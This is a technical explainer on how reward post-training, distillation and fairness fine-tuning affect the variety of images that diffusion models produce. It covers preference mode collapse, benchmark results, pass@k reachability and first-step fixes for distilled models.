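The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To make an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, often in 25 to 50 steps. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole image, so images from the same prompt differ only because of their starting noise. A language model, by contrast, makes a new random choice at every token.

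Users can also change the guidance strength, which controls how much the sampler exaggerates the difference, at each step, between a prediction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it. Stronger guidance tends to make images follow the prompt more closely, but *T-DIG* (2026) notes that strong guidance reduces their variety. Guidance is a sampling setting, like temperature in a language model, so a fair comparison of two models has to control for it. Changes to sampling can also increase variety. Wu and Farnia found less variety in SDXL's images than in real ones, and closed about a fifth of that gap without retraining the model.

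Developers post-train image generators much as they do language models, using rewards or pairs of preferred and rejected images. They also use distillation, which trains a "student" model to produce in a few steps what the original "teacher" produces in many.

Reinforcement learning needs random choices whose probabilities it can adjust. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, therefore adds noise at every step during training. Each step becomes a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose width the developer fixes. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so training cannot change the entropy of a step. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that the variety of images still collapses.

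Training can make an image generator's outputs less varied without making its noise less random. Suppose an "image" is a single number, and the model turns noise z into 5 + z. If training changes this to 5 + 0.1z, the noise is as random as before, but the outputs are only a tenth as spread out. An entropy bonus on the individual generation steps can't prevent this, so developers have to measure variety in the images themselves.

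### Preference mode collapse

Reward training often gives images a uniform look. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe models that converge on glossy, overexposed pictures and nearly identical faces. They call this preference mode collapse and attribute it to biases in the reward model.

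Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts and measures four kinds of variety. It compares faces using embeddings from a face-recognition network, and compares the range of painting styles with that of real paintings. For layout, it measures how little the positions of objects overlap across images from the same prompt. For tone, it adds up the spread in brightness, contrast and saturation. These are the results for FLUX.1-dev and four versions of it trained with the same reward model:

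| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Range of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Most of these prompts specify the variation, such as "an elderly South Asian woman" or a painting "in the style of Rococo". The benchmark therefore mainly tests steerability, and only the layout score measures variety across repeated outputs. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the original model's range of styles even though the prompts named particular styles.

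D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own method, which corrects the reward before training the generator. The reward model scores an image by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's embedding e. While the generator stays frozen, the method learns a vector b that raises the scores of the generator's existing images when added to the prompt's embedding. It then combines two shifted embeddings:

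corrected embedding = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, rescaled to a standard length. If we ignore the rescaling, the result is e + 2b. The generator then trains on scores calculated with the corrected embedding. This helps, plausibly because the original images already score well, which leaves less to gain from making them glossier.

D²-Align scored better than the original model on all four measures, but the comparison with the other methods is uneven. It trained the generator for only 20 steps, whereas DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of the variety, so shorter training may explain part of the advantage. The reward correction seems to help too, since D²-Align did worse without it.

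Other methods also reduce the loss of variety. *ReNFT* (2026) changes the last 50 steps of reward training and ends with 55% to 59% more variety than ordinary training, but about 1% less reward.

### New layouts with less variety

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) applied the pass@k test to images. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that Flow-GRPO's developers had trained on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether an image matches its prompt. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts that had not appeared in training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

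| Skill | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@32, base | Pass@32, trained | Base images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Two objects | 50 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| Counting | 55 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 8 |
| Colours | 71 | 89 | 96 | 97 | 5 |
| Two objects in different colours | 37 | 79 | 90 | 98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16 | 94 | 69 | 100 | more than 128 |

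On the first four skills, training mostly made the model more reliable on prompts it could already solve within 32 attempts. There was little room for any other result, because the base model could already solve nearly all the prompts for these skills within that limit.

By contrast, post-training expanded the set of spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", that the model could produce within 128 samples. The base model failed 31 of these prompts in all 32 attempts, and 11 of them in all 128 attempts of a longer test. The trained model solved those 11 prompts 92% of the time.

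Zhang and Liu put more weight on another result, that the trained model solved relation prompts 91% to 97% of the time on average, whether the base model had solved them often, rarely or never. They argue that under reweighting, a prompt's final success rate would still depend on its starting rate. But strong reweighting can make that dependence hard to see. If training multiplies the odds of success by 10,000, a prompt that starts at 0.1% ends at 91% and one that starts at 10% ends at 99.9%.

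Their own training runs used only prompts about spatial relations and left out 20 kinds of object. After 78,000 training images, the model's success rate on prompts that the base model had never solved was 45% when both objects had appeared in training, but only 14% when neither had. This fits the idea that training on some prompts can improve results on others through shared weights, but at this stage the model had not learned a rule for "left of" that worked equally well for every object. Each result comes from a single run.

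The released model could solve more prompts, but its images for each prompt became more alike. The mean embedding distance between them fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and it fell most on spatial relations, where the model tended to repeat one standard layout. Some of this drop is because the model made fewer mistakes, since wrong images also vary. Training can therefore make new outputs reachable and still reduce diversity.

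The detector also affects what counts as unreachable. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong every time. Training with a KL penalty did not change this. A version trained without the penalty drew a purple animal every time, but also gave every image the same pale background.

### The first step of a distilled model

Distillation gives unusually direct evidence that a model can lose variety and still be able to produce it. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) compared SDXL, which took 50 steps and 9.2 seconds per image, with a distilled version that took 4 steps and 0.64 seconds. Across five prompts, the mean distance between images was 0.337 for the original model and 0.264 for the distilled one. Using the original model for only the first step, and the distilled model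 for the rest, raised the distance to 0.350.

The first step matters because the distilled model determines an image's composition almost immediately, whereas the original takes about 30% of its steps. The hybrid doesn't prove that the distilled model had kept its variety, since the original model supplies the first step. Gandikota and Bau also found that skipping the distilled model's first step increased variety but somewhat reduced quality. That is better evidence of suppression, because every remaining step uses the distilled model.

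A very small change can restore lost diversity. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and added 72,192 trainable parameters, about 0.004% of the student's total, that act only in the first step. They trained these to reproduce the teacher's first move from the same noise. Diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.294, above the teacher's 0.269, while two of the quality scores fell by about 1%. The added parameters are the same for every prompt and noise sample, so they can't store particular images. Most of the recovered diversity must therefore depend on abilities the frozen student already had.

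The student's higher score doesn't show that it has a wider range than its teacher. Tang and colleagues ran the teacher at a guidance strength of 7, which reduces variety. Weaker guidance might have raised the teacher's score.

### Balancing who appears in the pictures

Image models often draw people in a given occupation as mostly one gender or race. In 2023, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model with a loss that compares the mix of perceived gender, race or age in its images with a target mix chosen by the developer. Like stance-distribution matching for opinions, the loss rewards a good distribution instead of a single good output, so the fine-tuned model's images can vary more on the chosen attribute than the base model's.

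Whether this makes new images reachable depends on how rare they were. Suppose a base model draws a woman in 3% of its images of an electrician. A user who generates 100 images has a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman, so raising the share to 50% is reweighting at that sample size, although it increases the effective number of genders from 1.14 to 2. If the original share were 0.01%, the user would have only a 1% chance of seeing a woman in 100 images, and raising the share to 50% would be expansion.

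But the user could also ask for "a female electrician". If the base model reliably draws one, fine-tuning has changed only the default, because a reasonable prompt could already produce the image. Base models often fail at other explicit requests, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, and in those cases fine-tuning could also widen the range of images that reasonable prompts can produce.

Balancing one attribute also doesn't guarantee variety in others. A model that drew the same man half the time and the same woman the other half would meet an even gender target. To avoid this, a developer would have to reward variety in faces too. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, DisCo, which compares every pair of faces in an image and penalises pairs that look too alike.
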